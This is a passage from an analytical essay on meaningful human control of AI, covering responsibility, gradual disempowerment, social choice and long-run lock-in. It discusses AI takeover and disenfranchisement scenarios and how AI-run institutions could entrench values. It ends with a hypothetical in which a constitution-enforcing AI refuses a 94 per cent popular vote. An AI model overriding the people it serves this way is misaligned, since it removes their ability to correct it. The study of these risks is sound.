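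An engineer would have to examine roughly 360 comparable systems and find no fault in any of them to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a fault was below 0.8 per cent.

Another argument applies even when there are no accidents. Nyholm notes that people usually regard being under someone else's control as bad in itself, and cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who is known for arguing that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The master may never interfere, but the slave lives well only because the master allows it. The comparison is imperfect, since a water system will not turn cruel. But the engineer had to decide what the software would treat as a good reason, and the farmers cannot overturn that decision. This will not trouble somebody who cares only about harvests, but anyone who thinks people should run their own affairs, including badly, will think the farmers have lost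 something even if the harvest never fails.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) doubt that people need control over AI systems at all. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry even after a great harvest, so influence over things is not what matters in the end. People might therefore stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling an AI system.

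The motivating version of the valley's system looks much better by this measure. If the farmers decide to give up their orchards and bring back the salmon, and the gates adjust, they have set a goal and reached it without touching a switch. But Chin and colleagues also require that people can keep resetting their goals. On the normative reading, the farmers can't, because the system would help them pursue a new goal, such as bringing back the salmon, only if the software already rated it as the one they had most reason to pursue.

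The two views are therefore closer than they look. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. If the farmers could dig a canal around the sealed gates, they would still control their water, though not the machine. Being able to dig that canal could count as a power to intervene, because the farmers need only some way to make a different decision take effect.

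People's power over a system doesn't have to take effect immediately either. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop and it stops at once, in the middle of a motorway. A car that first found a safe place to pull over would give its passenger all the control worth having. Similarly, a bank still controls its money when a time lock prevents anyone from opening the safe before nine.

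Horowitz and Scharre's thrown rock is harder to accommodate, because the thrower can't recall it, yet nobody thinks it is out of control. Unlike the valley's system, a rock is in flight only briefly, and the thrower can see where it will land. The artillery officer's munition lies between the two, because the officer can't call it back but it destroys itself after two hours. A sensible rule would let people start something they can't stop only if it is brief and limited enough for them to foresee what it will do. Article 36 wanted something similar when it insisted on control over individual attacks.

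### Can it be wrong to control a machine?

The case for a power to intervene assumes that control over machines is good to have. Nyholm observes that people do not think all control is good. They admire a gymnast's control over her own body, and the Stoics counted self-control as a virtue, but people object to someone wanting to control another adult, with slavery as the extreme case.

Nyholm applies both attitudes to AI. When a hospital uses an AI system, the system can count as an extension of the hospital's agency, and controlling it is a kind of self-control. Losing control of it is a little like getting drunk and then driving. But if an AI system were a person, its owners would face what Nyholm calls a *control dilemma*, because giving up control might be unsafe and keeping control might be wrong.

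Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but thinks a close resemblance is enough to raise moral problems. When Elon Musk presented Tesla's humanoid robot in 2021, he assured the audience that people could outrun and overpower it. That sounds prudent for a faceless machine, but worse for Erica, a robot that the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like a real woman. Complete control over Erica might wrong nobody, but it would symbolize one person's control over another. Nyholm therefore advises against building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

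In a 2023 reply, as Chin and colleagues summarize it, Daniela Vacek argued that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. Complete control would defeat the purpose of an autonomous system. Even a jealous partner doesn't want complete control over the other person, such as deciding how often they blink. Vacek also denies that considerable control over people is always wrong. Teachers have it over pupils, and heads of department have it over their staff. This control is limited to the role, so an employer may check employees' work but has no say in their religion.

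The first half of the reply removes most of the problem, because meaningful human control never required complete control. The second half is less convincing for machines that might be persons. An employee can resign and a pupil will eventually leave school, but nobody proposes to let the machine leave. Dismissal also doesn't end an employee's existence. If an AI system were ever a person, its owners would need far more justification for erasing it than for taking it off a job.

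Meaningful human control requires only that people be able to remove an AI system from its job. If a system operates sluice gates for a group of farmers, for example, the farmers must be able to take control of the gates away from it. The standard can leave open whether they may also delete the system, which depends on its moral status.

### Can someone be responsible without control?

Matthias began from the premise that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Some twenty years later, The Irish Times (2023) reported renewed debate among researchers about the resulting responsibility gap as tools such as ChatGPT spread. If the premise is false, there may be no gap, and one of the main reasons for requiring meaningful human control disappears.

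The law often holds people responsible for things they did not control. Under *vicarious liability*, a bakery pays when its driver carelessly hits a parked car, even if the owner was asleep at the time. In *Vicarious liability*, Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022) propose a similar solution for harm from design defects in AI, for which they think nobody can fittingly be held responsible at present. (Glavaničová is Vacek's earlier name.) People can also accept responsibility by agreement, as a guarantor does by signing for someone else's loan.

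Davidovic suggests that if the only purpose of human control is to make someone responsible, even an arbitrary assignment of responsibility might be enough, as long as it is clear. Kozlovski rejects this for the tracing condition, using the case of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in 2018. Designating the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible would not satisfy the condition, because that person would also need suitable training and a car in which they could do something about the danger.

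People probably use the word "responsibility" for several things. Kozlovski separates three kinds with the example of Herbert, a personnel executive who turns down a job applicant called April. In one version, Herbert relies on accredited software that has a hidden bias against Black women. He may be *answerable* to April, though the software might not give him much of an explanation to offer. Kozlovski reports an argument by Baum and colleagues that Herbert is not *accountable*, or open to blame, because he could not have known about the bias. The third kind, *attributability*, concerns whether an action reflects a person's own values, so holding Herbert responsible in this sense would mean calling him a bigot.

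An employment contract can determine who must explain the decision to April, and a statute can determine who must compensate her. But neither can make Herbert a bigot, or make it fair to blame him for something he could not have known. Blame still seems to require some control, at least at an earlier point, so the original argument for the standard holds in a narrower form.

However, responsibility is poor evidence of control. In the valley, the engineer must answer for the sluice gates, can be blamed if they fail, and could insure all forty harvests. This leaves no responsibility gap, but the farmers still can't stop the system. A regulator who checked only whether somebody was responsible would approve the system.

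### What an amended standard would contain

An amended standard would keep tracking and tracing and add three requirements:

1. **A stated purpose.** Whoever claims that a system is under control says what the control is for, who holds it, and whose reasons the system has to track.
2. **A power to intervene.** People with a legitimate say over the task can restrict, change, replace or stop the system in time to prevent serious harm, and the system cannot prevent them. If nobody can recall an action after it starts, the action must be limited enough for the person who starts it to foresee its effects.
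3. **A connection between power and understanding.** The person who understands the system can use the power to intervene, or can warn those who hold it and expect them to listen.

Naming someone who will pay or explain does not count towards any of these. The standard covers only power over the task, and does not give anyone a right to dominate or destroy a system that might be a person.

The valley's system would now fail the test on either reading of "reasons". The officer's munition could pass the test when used over an empty stretch of front, even with a jammed radio, but would probably fail it over a market town.

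People can also have a power to intervene that is useless to them. Suppose the engineer comes back and unseals the controls, but by then the farmers have planted thirsty crops that need the system's precise timing to survive, and the last person who could work the gates by hand has died. The farmers can switch the system off, but they would lose the harvest. An assessor should therefore ask what people would lose by using the power, as well as whether they have it. The farmers could find out by running the gates themselves for one week every year.

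## Can the standard be applied to a whole society?

The standard can apply to a whole society, but whoever applies it must specify which people count as the controllers and test institutions together as well as one at a time. Every institution could be under somebody's control while the public lost its influence over all of them. Some researchers think this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, because companies and governments would gradually stop needing people.

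### From one machine to a country

A handful of people control a weapon or a car, but in a society the controller is the public, which acts through votes, purchases, work and protest. Chin and colleagues allow for such a controller, because they count a company, a nation or even humanity as an entity that can be in control if it can set goals. The public controls institutions in which AI may do more and more of the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) groups these institutions into three large systems: the economy, the state and culture.

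Tracking and tracing are harder to apply to a society because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote them for machines, so the versions in this table are extrapolations. The tracking version is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by an *aligned* economy or state, which is one that gives people what they want.

| | For one machine | For a society | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | An officer or a driver | A public | Chin and colleagues |
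| What they control | A weapon or a car | The economy, the state and culture | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Tracking | The machine would behave differently if the relevant reasons or facts were different | Institutions would act differently if citizens' reasons, or the facts that bear on them, were different | Extrapolation |
| Tracing | Somebody understands the machine and their own responsibility for it | The people who run institutions understand what these do and accept that the public may hold them responsible | Extrapolation |
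| Power to intervene | People can stop or replace the machine | The public can change the rules, remove the people in charge and take work back from AI | Extrapolation |

Perhaps no public has ever controlled its society in this sense. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who call control a fantasy and argue that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. Watson and Brezovec would rather observe how a system works and shape the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is already a kind of indirect control. For example, a delivery company controls its deliveries through routes and bonuses, although its managers don't drive the vehicles.

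That reply seems right, but it makes the standard comparative. Citizens have never fully controlled an economy, so an assessor can ask whether a change of mind among them still makes as much difference as it used to.

### When every part is under control

A city might have three AI systems that affect housing. One sets rents for a large landlord, one approves mortgages for a bank, and one advises the planning office on what to build. Each does what its owner wants and would behave differently if the owner's reasons changed. Each also has a manager who understands it and is accountable for it.

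A landlord's system raises rents wherever house prices go up. A bank's system lends more to investors wherever rents go up, which pushes up house prices. Meanwhile, the planning system favours offices over flats because offices bring in more tax. After ten years, nurses can't afford to live within an hour of their hospital.

Nobody wanted this outcome. An inspector who tested the systems one at a time would pass all three, but together they fail both conditions. Most residents think nurses should be able to live near the hospital, but that reason doesn't affect what any of the systems does. No manager understands the loop between rents and loans or has accepted responsibility for it.

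Losses that look harmless one at a time can also multiply. Suppose a country hands twenty tasks to AI, from assessing taxes to drafting laws, and each handover keeps 95 per cent of the influence people had just before it. The influence left at the end is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36 per cent of what people started with. It falls below half at the fourteenth handover, although an official who reviewed that handover alone would see a loss of only 5 per cent.

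The figures are invented, and nobody can measure influence this precisely. The calculation also holds only if each handover removes a new share of the remaining influence. If a government automates a form and then automates the clerk who only checked that form, the second step may remove very little. Still, the calculation shows why approving each step separately is a poor way to protect total influence.

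### How institutions could stop needing people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions on their side explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI replaces people in these roles, they first lose the implicit influence, and then much of the explicit influence that relied on it.

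**The economy.** People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and because the buyers earn money from their own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent of it for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, most of the money now paid to workers will go elsewhere. Without redistribution, people will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

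Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI even if their managers would rather keep people in charge. Training an expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make people less useful before AI is ready to do their work.

The early stages of disempowerment could look good. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. They also distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

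Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people because they depended on them for taxes and military service. *Rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state.

Governments also need people to enforce their orders, and soldiers or police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automating the security forces would weaken this restraint even if every weapon were under meaningful human control. If a thousand officers each understood and answered for a hundred armed drones, they could replace 100,000 soldiers, and the government would then need only those officers' cooperation.

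**Culture.** Harmful ideas used to need people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now produce, select and repeat ideas too, so this limit may weaken. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, though it did little harm.

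*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats disempowerment as beginning in culture, because people form the values there that they use to govern the economy and the state. Disempowerment probably doesn't have to start there, since a company can replace its staff without first changing anybody's values. But culture does create a special problem for the tracking condition. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on X's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

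A government with such a feed could bring citizens' wishes into line with its policies. The policies would match what citizens wanted, and would change if citizens changed their minds, but the government would influence whether they did. Fischer and Ravizza's theory helps here by requiring a person's decisions to come from a process that is their own. A public's reasons should likewise come from a process that its members would accept if they knew how it worked. This is hard to check because people have always taken many of their values from parents, priests and newspapers.

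Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that could let the three systems keep each other in check can also spread the damage, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy coffee again, but they now rely on the state for that income, while the state no longer depends on them.

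### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real people organise and fight back, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, before the AI arrives.

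Jedlička also borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that people who don't go through lose to those who do. That reply is strong when applied to a company with many rivals, but weaker for a large country that can regulate its whole market.

The complaint about feedback is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they explain how efforts to do so could fail. They also believe people can still intervene, though they admit nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process. But explaining how resistance could fail doesn't show that it will, and they give far more attention to the pressures than to the people who might resist them.

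A small change to the calculation about handovers shows how much depends on this. In the second row below, people win back, after each handover, a tenth of all the influence they have lost so far. In the third row, they do so only after each of the first ten handovers.

| What happens after each handover | Influence left after twenty |
|---|---|
| People win nothing back | 36% |
| People win back a tenth of their losses each time | 70% |
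| People win back a tenth of their losses, but only ten times | 45% |

With steady resistance, influence levels off at about 69 per cent however many handovers follow, rather than falling towards zero. So the dispute is largely about whether people will keep the ability to resist. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and much of the successful resistance in history took place in societies that needed their people. Jedlička's objection is therefore more convincing for the next few handovers than for the last few.

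History also gives some reason to doubt that institutions serve only the people they need. Pensioners mostly don't work or fight, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have working children, and that Norway still relies on its citizens for much else. Neither case shows what a state would do if it needed almost nobody, but Norway does suggest that institutions people build while they have leverage can survive after the state comes to depend on those people less.

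Delegation is also not the same as disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because people may keep effective rights to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The standard allows for this, since it never required people to do the work themselves. But as with the farmers' switch, a right to revise can become too expensive to use. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence.

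### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues, who define control by goals instead of reasons, set four requirements for any entity that is to be in control:

1. **Goal-setting.** It can set goals that it has a realistic chance of reaching, and can change them when they fail or no longer seem worthwhile.
2. **A control loop.** It can sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense what the intervention changed.
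3. **Requisite variety.** It has enough different responses, and enough strength, for the problems it meets. A heating system that copes with a mild evening but not with a blizzard does not control the temperature of the house.
4. **Goal alignment.** The goals of its parts support the goals of the whole and do not obstruct one another.

Humanity can sometimes complete a control loop, even though it has no central authority and nobody designed one for it. Scientists found that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering.

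Most of humanity's goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another, although the United Nations has set some deliberately, such as the Sustainable Development Goals. Chin and colleagues worry that followers of a movement that wants AI to succeed humanity might willingly give up setting goals. They suggest that the slowness of international institutions may be useful, since it gives people time to see whether a new goal is good for them.

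Their concern about variety covers a risk that tests of single systems miss. Societies survive shocks partly because their members make different mistakes. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market for business access to language models. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is one in five. An audit of any one employer would show the same error rate in both cases.

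Chin and colleagues suggest borrowing a remedy from banking, where regulators require larger financial reserves from banks whose failure would do more damage to the world economy. The regulators keep the category with the highest reserve requirement empty to deter any bank from growing into it. An AI company's duties could similarly increase with the number of institutions that rely on it.

The framework also covers cases where people lose control even though every AI system remains under someone's control. Suppose people flood a court with fake evidence made by AI. Each program does exactly what its user wants and would pass the tests of tracking and tracing, and the judges may not use AI at all. But the court has more evidence than it can check, so it has lost some of its ability to find out what happened.

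But tracking and tracing can also reveal a failure that the four requirements can miss. A country could set a goal of reducing benefit fraud and reliably reach it, while nobody could explain to an innocent claimant why their payments had stopped. The country would control its goal, but the claimant would have nobody to hold responsible. Chin and colleagues themselves cite Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven when they recommend human oversight of AI in military decisions. It makes sense to use tracking and tracing for particular decisions and the four requirements for the institutions as a whole.

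Variety and alignment are in tension. Chin and colleagues note that rules which make the parts of an organisation work together often limit what each part can do. A public might therefore want its courts, universities and local councils to have some freedom to disagree with the majority, because a country whose institutions all respond in the same way has fewer options when that response is wrong.

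### One informed ruler

The tracing condition requires only one suitable person. Suppose a president understands every AI system in the government and accepts full responsibility for what the systems do. The systems all carry out the president's wishes and would act differently if those wishes changed. If the president's reasons are the relevant ones, this government meets both conditions, even though the citizens have no say in it.

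This result is acceptable for a weapon, because a chain of command is supposed to put particular officers in charge, but for a society it would count a dictatorship as a success. Chin and colleagues' framework does not rule this out either, because a nation with one ruler can set goals and reach them. They insist that anyone who talks about control should specify who has it and at what level, which exposes the problem without solving it.

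Owners raise a milder version of the same problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through legal entities called A-corps, which would have human owners. This should help with tracing, because there would be somebody to approach when an agent did harm. The paper considers the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. It replies that the profits of automation have to go somewhere, that owners are not naturally inclined to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own aims, and that other kinds of disempowerment call for political remedies. The point about owners is reasonable, but their reluctance protects them more than everyone else. If a hundred people owned all the A-corps, every agent would have an owner, but the public would still have little control.

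Requiring institutions to track citizens' reasons instead of the ruler's does not fully solve the problem. If "reasons" means what people ought to want, a wise and kind president could pass the test without letting citizens decide anything, just as the water system could pass it even though nobody could stop it. The public therefore also needs the power to remove the people who answer for its institutions. If "reasons" means what citizens actually want, somebody has to decide how to combine the different wishes of millions of people.

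### Combining many people's wishes

*Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply it to AI by treating an AI system as a voting rule. The system receives a request, X, together with the stated preferences of *n* stakeholders, P₁ to Pₙ, and produces an outcome, Y:

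f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Stakeholders include everyone the system affects, which may be the whole public. For the city's planning system, X could be a vacant site, and Y would be what the system recommends building there. The preferences could come from tenants, homeowners, hospital staff and others.

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by *axioms*, which are properties that a good rule should have. Bachmann and colleagues adapt several of them:

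- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which stakeholder holds which preference. A dictator's system fails, because it matters a great deal which preferences are the dictator's.
- **Participation:** nobody gets a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by staying silent.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers flats to offices on a site and flats are possible, the system does not choose offices.
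- **Proportionality:** over many decisions, a group that makes up a fifth of the stakeholders can influence at least a fifth of the outcomes.

Requiring anonymity would rule out the informed ruler, but Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can also meet this requirement by ignoring everyone equally. They add that anonymity may not be desirable, since some people have more at stake than others.

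Proportionality addresses a weakness of simple majorities. Suppose homeowners make up 51 per cent of the city and tenants 49 per cent, and they disagree about 100 sites. If the majority decides each site, homeowners win all 100 and tenants' votes have no effect. Each decision looks fair by itself, so testing one decision at a time would again miss the problem. Under proportionality, tenants would influence about 49 of the decisions.

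AI systems are too complicated for anyone to prove that they always satisfy an axiom, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often a system violates it. An assessor could run the planning system on 200 sites with the preferences of five groups, then run it again with each group left out in turn, which gives 1,000 comparisons. If taking part makes a group worse off in 30 of those comparisons, the violation rate for the participation axiom is 3 per cent.

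A system that ignored everybody could get the best score on this test, zero, because taking part would change nothing. The assessor should therefore also record how often the recommendation changes when preferences change. To test for unanimity, the assessor needs a list of what the city could build. Otherwise a system that only ever proposed offices would pass even if everyone preferred flats, because flats would never count as an available outcome.

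Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should have a say in whether to build an AI system, which data to train it on, what to optimise and how good it must be before anyone uses it. When groups disagree about a threshold, using the median limits the influence of extreme demands. If five groups would accept error rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40 per cent, the median is 3. If the last group would accept 90 instead of 40, the median stays at 3, while the average rises from 10.2 to 20.2.

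The tracking condition lacks a way to tell whether a system responds to a whole public instead of to whoever is operating it, and the proposal would supply one. However, Bachmann and colleagues do not specify who the stakeholders are or how much weight each deserves. They want people to settle such questions democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advice, but somebody must first choose the council, and it could not include people who are not yet born.

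The other gap concerns whoever runs the system. Bachmann and colleagues exclude the company in control from the list of stakeholders because it ultimately decides what the function looks like. The informed ruler is in the same position. A president could install a planning system that satisfied every axiom, accept its recommendations for years, and replace it the first time it recommended something unwelcome. Even with good voting rules, the public therefore still needs to be able to stop the president from doing so.

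Few citizens would have time to state preferences about 200 building sites. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could argue for each person's interests. These delegates would make large-scale participation more practical, but each would be an AI agent acting for a principal and would need the same oversight as the agent that neglected a group leader's students.

### What could anyone measure?

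Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of human influence. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they would measure how much of the content that is widely read or watched is still created by people. For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in making policy and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough sign of whether people can understand it.

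Most of these indicators measure participation, which is easier to count than control. The button-presser in Article 36's example participates in every attack without having meaningful control. Conversely, voters could keep full power to change a country's regulations even if AI wrote most of them. Wages would also be a poor warning sign if they rise before they collapse.

Employment figures have a related weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams win because they are efficient, but their work fits human values less well than the work of people without AI, important work could drift away from those values while employment stayed high.

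A more direct measurement, based on the tracking condition, is to see what happens when citizens change their minds. If the city's voters elect a council that promises flats to replace one that promised offices, an assessor can record how much and how quickly the building plans change, then compare the result with similar past elections. A small or slow change might be caused by something other than a loss of control, such as a shortage of builders. To narrow down the explanation, the assessor could give the planning system the old and new preferences for the same sites and compare its recommendations.

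Other measurements would show whether people could still take work back from AI. A government could report what share of its revenue comes from its citizens' work, how many officials could run each service without AI, and how long the service would last if its AI supplier withdrew. It could test the last two figures by switching off one AI system for a day, as a hospital tests its emergency generator.

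Sienicki and Sienicki point out that no agreed scale exists for a society's capacity to control AI. Anyone who combined these measurements into a single index would have to decide how many points a free election is worth compared with a working paper-based tax office. An average could also hide a complete failure, as it did for the car that scored zero for tracing. Publishing the figures separately every year would be more useful, because citizens could see which ones were falling while they still had the influence to act.

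## Can people today, or later, control the long-run future in this sense?

People today cannot foresee or steer the long-run future in detail, but they can leave later people able to change what they inherit. Advanced AI could remove that ability by letting one generation enforce its choices long after its death. That generation, rather than the people alive at the time, would then control the future.

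### What earlier generations controlled

Benjamin Franklin's 1789 *Codicil to his Will* left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with a 200-year plan for the money. The cities would lend it at 5 per cent interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there. After a century each fund would hold £131,000. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years, after which it would have grown to £4,061,000.

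The arithmetic was right, but the apprenticeship system died out. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*, Boston gave up on the loans and invested in the stock market, and by 1907 Philadelphia's fund held less than a quarter of what Franklin projected. Time's *Ben's Bad Calculation* adds that many borrowers kept the money, and that Boston later lent its share to medical students. In 1990 Philadelphia planned to spend its share promoting tourism, until a public outcry led a panel to recommend training young people in trades instead.

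Franklin had little control over any of this, and half expected as much. In the codicil, he called the plan perhaps "a vain fancy" and left the final sum to the cities and states, "not presuming to carry my views farther". But the money stayed useful because the plan failed in its details, since a trustee who followed it exactly would still have been looking for married apprentices in 1990.

Over such a period, nobody can foresee where a choice will lead, and the people who understood it at the start will be dead, so they can't answer for it. It is a less serious problem that later people don't exist yet, because tracking concerns what a system *would* do. An institution set up today can respond to later people's reasons without anyone having to guess now what those will be, just as a thermostat installed in summer can respond to a winter frost.

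It would also be unfair to expect people who build AI to have more foresight than anyone has ever had. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on how far people choose the direction of history, notes that a world with nuclear weapons, social media and climate change is hardly what people in the 1870s hoped to leave their great-great-grandchildren. They had some ability to understand long-term effects and to act together, but not enough to bring about the future they hoped for.

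Earlier people had even less control over the long-run future. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the example of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Jared Diamond called this the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

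A fairer test is whether people a century from now will be able to change what they inherit about as easily as people today can change what the 1920s left behind. That is not a high standard, since nobody today can bring back an extinct species and eight billion people could not return to hunting and gathering. But people today can repeal almost any law their great-grandparents passed.

### Three ways to lose power

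Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that could happen to people if AI systems seized power:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Not all power over others is domination. A good basketball coach decides how the players train, but with their consent and for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they cannot get food and shelter or form friendships.
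- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The third matters most for the long-run future, because it can happen while daily life goes on as pleasantly as before. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep the Earth and flourish there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody forces people to do anything or takes their food, but they have no say in most of what civilisation does.

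Bales defines disenfranchisement as something that happens to humanity as a species. If a single dictator made every decision, humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be shaping civilisation, even though eight billion people would have lost their say. In a footnote, Bales allows that even if humans had died out, they could in a sense still direct civilisation if AI systems carried out their plan. Anyone assessing control therefore has to ask which humans have influence and whether they are alive.

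Bales thinks AI systems would be likely to disenfranchise humanity only if they had goals that reach far into the future and need vast resources. A program whose only goal is to give advice on one share trade within the next minute has no reason to take over civilisation. Bales thinks the existing arguments for expecting AI systems to have such far-reaching goals are speculative. But people might give AI systems these goals on purpose, to make their own choices last.

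### How AI could make a choice last

*Lock-in* usually means a state of affairs that later people cannot change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), instead define it by predictability. A feature of the future is locked in at some point if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They admit that this definition does not distinguish a society that made a rash and permanent choice from one that has thought carefully and is unlikely to change its mind, but still could. The two may look equally predictable to a forecaster, but only the second society is still in control, so the usual meaning is better for judging control.

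One argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. Such an institution would have to preserve the values, keep acting on them and survive its enemies.

**Preserving the values** is the easiest part. Writing loses much of what its authors thought, but an AI system could store a whole mind that can judge new cases. Keeping several copies and going by the majority protects the values from random damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different places so that one earthquake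 couldn't destroy them all.

**Acting on the values** is harder, because an AI system has to keep learning about a changing world and its goals might shift as it learns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting an untouched copy whenever a difficult question comes up. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and see whether they agree. If an argument kept unsettling the copies, the institution could keep them from hearing it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy altogether. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares consulting the untouched copy to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

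To survive, an institution would have to escape what has ended regimes so far, such as invasion, revolt, new technology and the deaths of leaders. An institution that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies, and loyal machines would not join a coup. The importance of leaders' deaths is less clear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that dictators who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

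Rulers would not need all these abilities at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each step has a nine-in-ten chance of success, the government has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of completing five steps, which would keep it in power for 310 years. If it instead faced a one-in-ten risk of losing power every decade, that chance would be only about 4 per cent. So a regime that looks fragile today could last a very long time if it learns to protect itself quickly enough.

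The usual objection is that the effects of people's choices wash out over time, as most of Franklin's did. MacAskill replies that the past may be a poor guide because the causes of change could end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on several favorable conditions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would support the institution, and that people will learn to give AI systems the goals they intend. They are also less sure about preventing every kind of drift than about preserving information.

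Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its control wouldn't last forever. That is little comfort to anyone living under it before then. Hanson's more useful objection is to MacAskill's wish for a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. A body with that much power could easily lock in its own values, which is what it was meant to prevent.

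### A constitution that lasts 200 years

Suppose the founders of an island republic agree on a constitution that guarantees elections, bans torture and requires half the land to remain farmland, partly so that the island can feed itself and partly because they love the countryside. They put an AI system in charge of enforcing it for 200 years and give the system command of the police. Each year the system restarts an untouched copy of itself to check for drift. Because the founders fear demagogues, they bar everyone, including themselves, from amending the text during that time.

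By year 120, a food factory in an old warehouse feeds everyone, and three generations of a family often share one flat. In a free and fair referendum, 94 per cent vote to build houses on a tenth of the farmland. The system checks its record of the founders' views, finds that they wanted fields for their own sake as well as for food, and refuses permission.

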